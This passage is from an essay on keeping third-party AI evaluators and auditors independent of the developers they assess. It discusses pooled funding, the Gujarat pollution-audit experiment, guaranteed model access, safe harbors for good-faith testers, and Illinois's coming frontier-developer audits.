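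The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, keeps the choice of grant recipients further from the companies. In 2025 it launched the Alignment Project with an initial £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were among the backers, and Amazon supplied cloud credits. The institute runs the grant competition, so researchers who want the credits have to convince the institute rather than Amazon.

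The best evidence for this separation comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other inspectors recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

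Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so the pooled fund alone may not explain their results. Their auditors could also measure a chimney's emissions without learning trade secrets, an advantage that AI evaluators lack. A pooled fund can pay for an evaluator's time, but it can't provide access to a developer's computers. If OpenAI could refuse any evaluator that the fund chose, evaluators would still have a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Pooling also wouldn't remove the interests that developers share. For example, they might all prefer tests that most current models pass.

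### Access that a developer cannot withdraw

Disclosure is the easiest remedy and would have prevented most of the anger over FrontierMath. But readers still have to work out how much a conflict mattered. METR's footnote on the Hugging Face report is frank, but nobody outside METR and OpenAI can tell from it how the report would have differed if METR had never needed OpenAI's cooperation again.

A law or contract could go further by guaranteeing access for a fixed period. If an evaluator knew it would have access to every major model for the next three years, it could criticise the first without endangering its work on the second. The guarantee would need to be detailed, since a developer can provide access but delay passwords or allow only a few requests an hour. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI expects "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, a term that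 is open to interpretation. Developers have some reason to be cautious about granting access. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

Evaluators who use only released models need a different protection. Testing a model's safeguards often means trying to get round them, which can break the provider's usage policy and lead to the tester losing their account. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue or suspend researchers for testing in good faith. Such a promise would let testers publish unfavourable results without asking permission first. It would help most with startups' products, which are usually on sale to anyone, and least with a developer's unreleased models.

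Rumman Chowdhury, who leads the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, complained that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor working under a legal duty can insist on seeing a document without depending entirely on the developer's goodwill.

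How independent the Illinois audits are in practice will depend heavily on who picks and pays the auditor. Suppose each of three honest auditors has a 20 per cent chance of missing a serious flaw. A developer that hires one of them has a 20 per cent chance of getting a clean report despite the flaw. If it can quietly hire all three and publish the best report, the chance rises to 49 per cent. Requiring the developer to name its auditor in advance and publish whatever that auditor concludes would remove this advantage.

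The depth of an audit matters as much as the auditor's finances. One proposal for auditing frontier developers has four levels of assurance, ranging from a time-limited review of particular systems to continuous checking designed to work even if someone is trying to deceive the auditor. METR's six days at OpenAI were much closer to the lowest level. At that level, even an auditor with no financial ties to the developer could miss a serious problem, because it would see mainly what the developer had chosen to show.

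Annual audits also give an auditor a reason to be lenient if the developer can replace it every year, because it wants next year's fee, even though the law requires an audit. A single appointment for several years, at a fee set in advance, would weaken that incentive. So would having the state assign auditors, as the researchers assigned them in Gujarat, but few firms yet know how to audit a frontier developer, and many of the people who do have worked for one.
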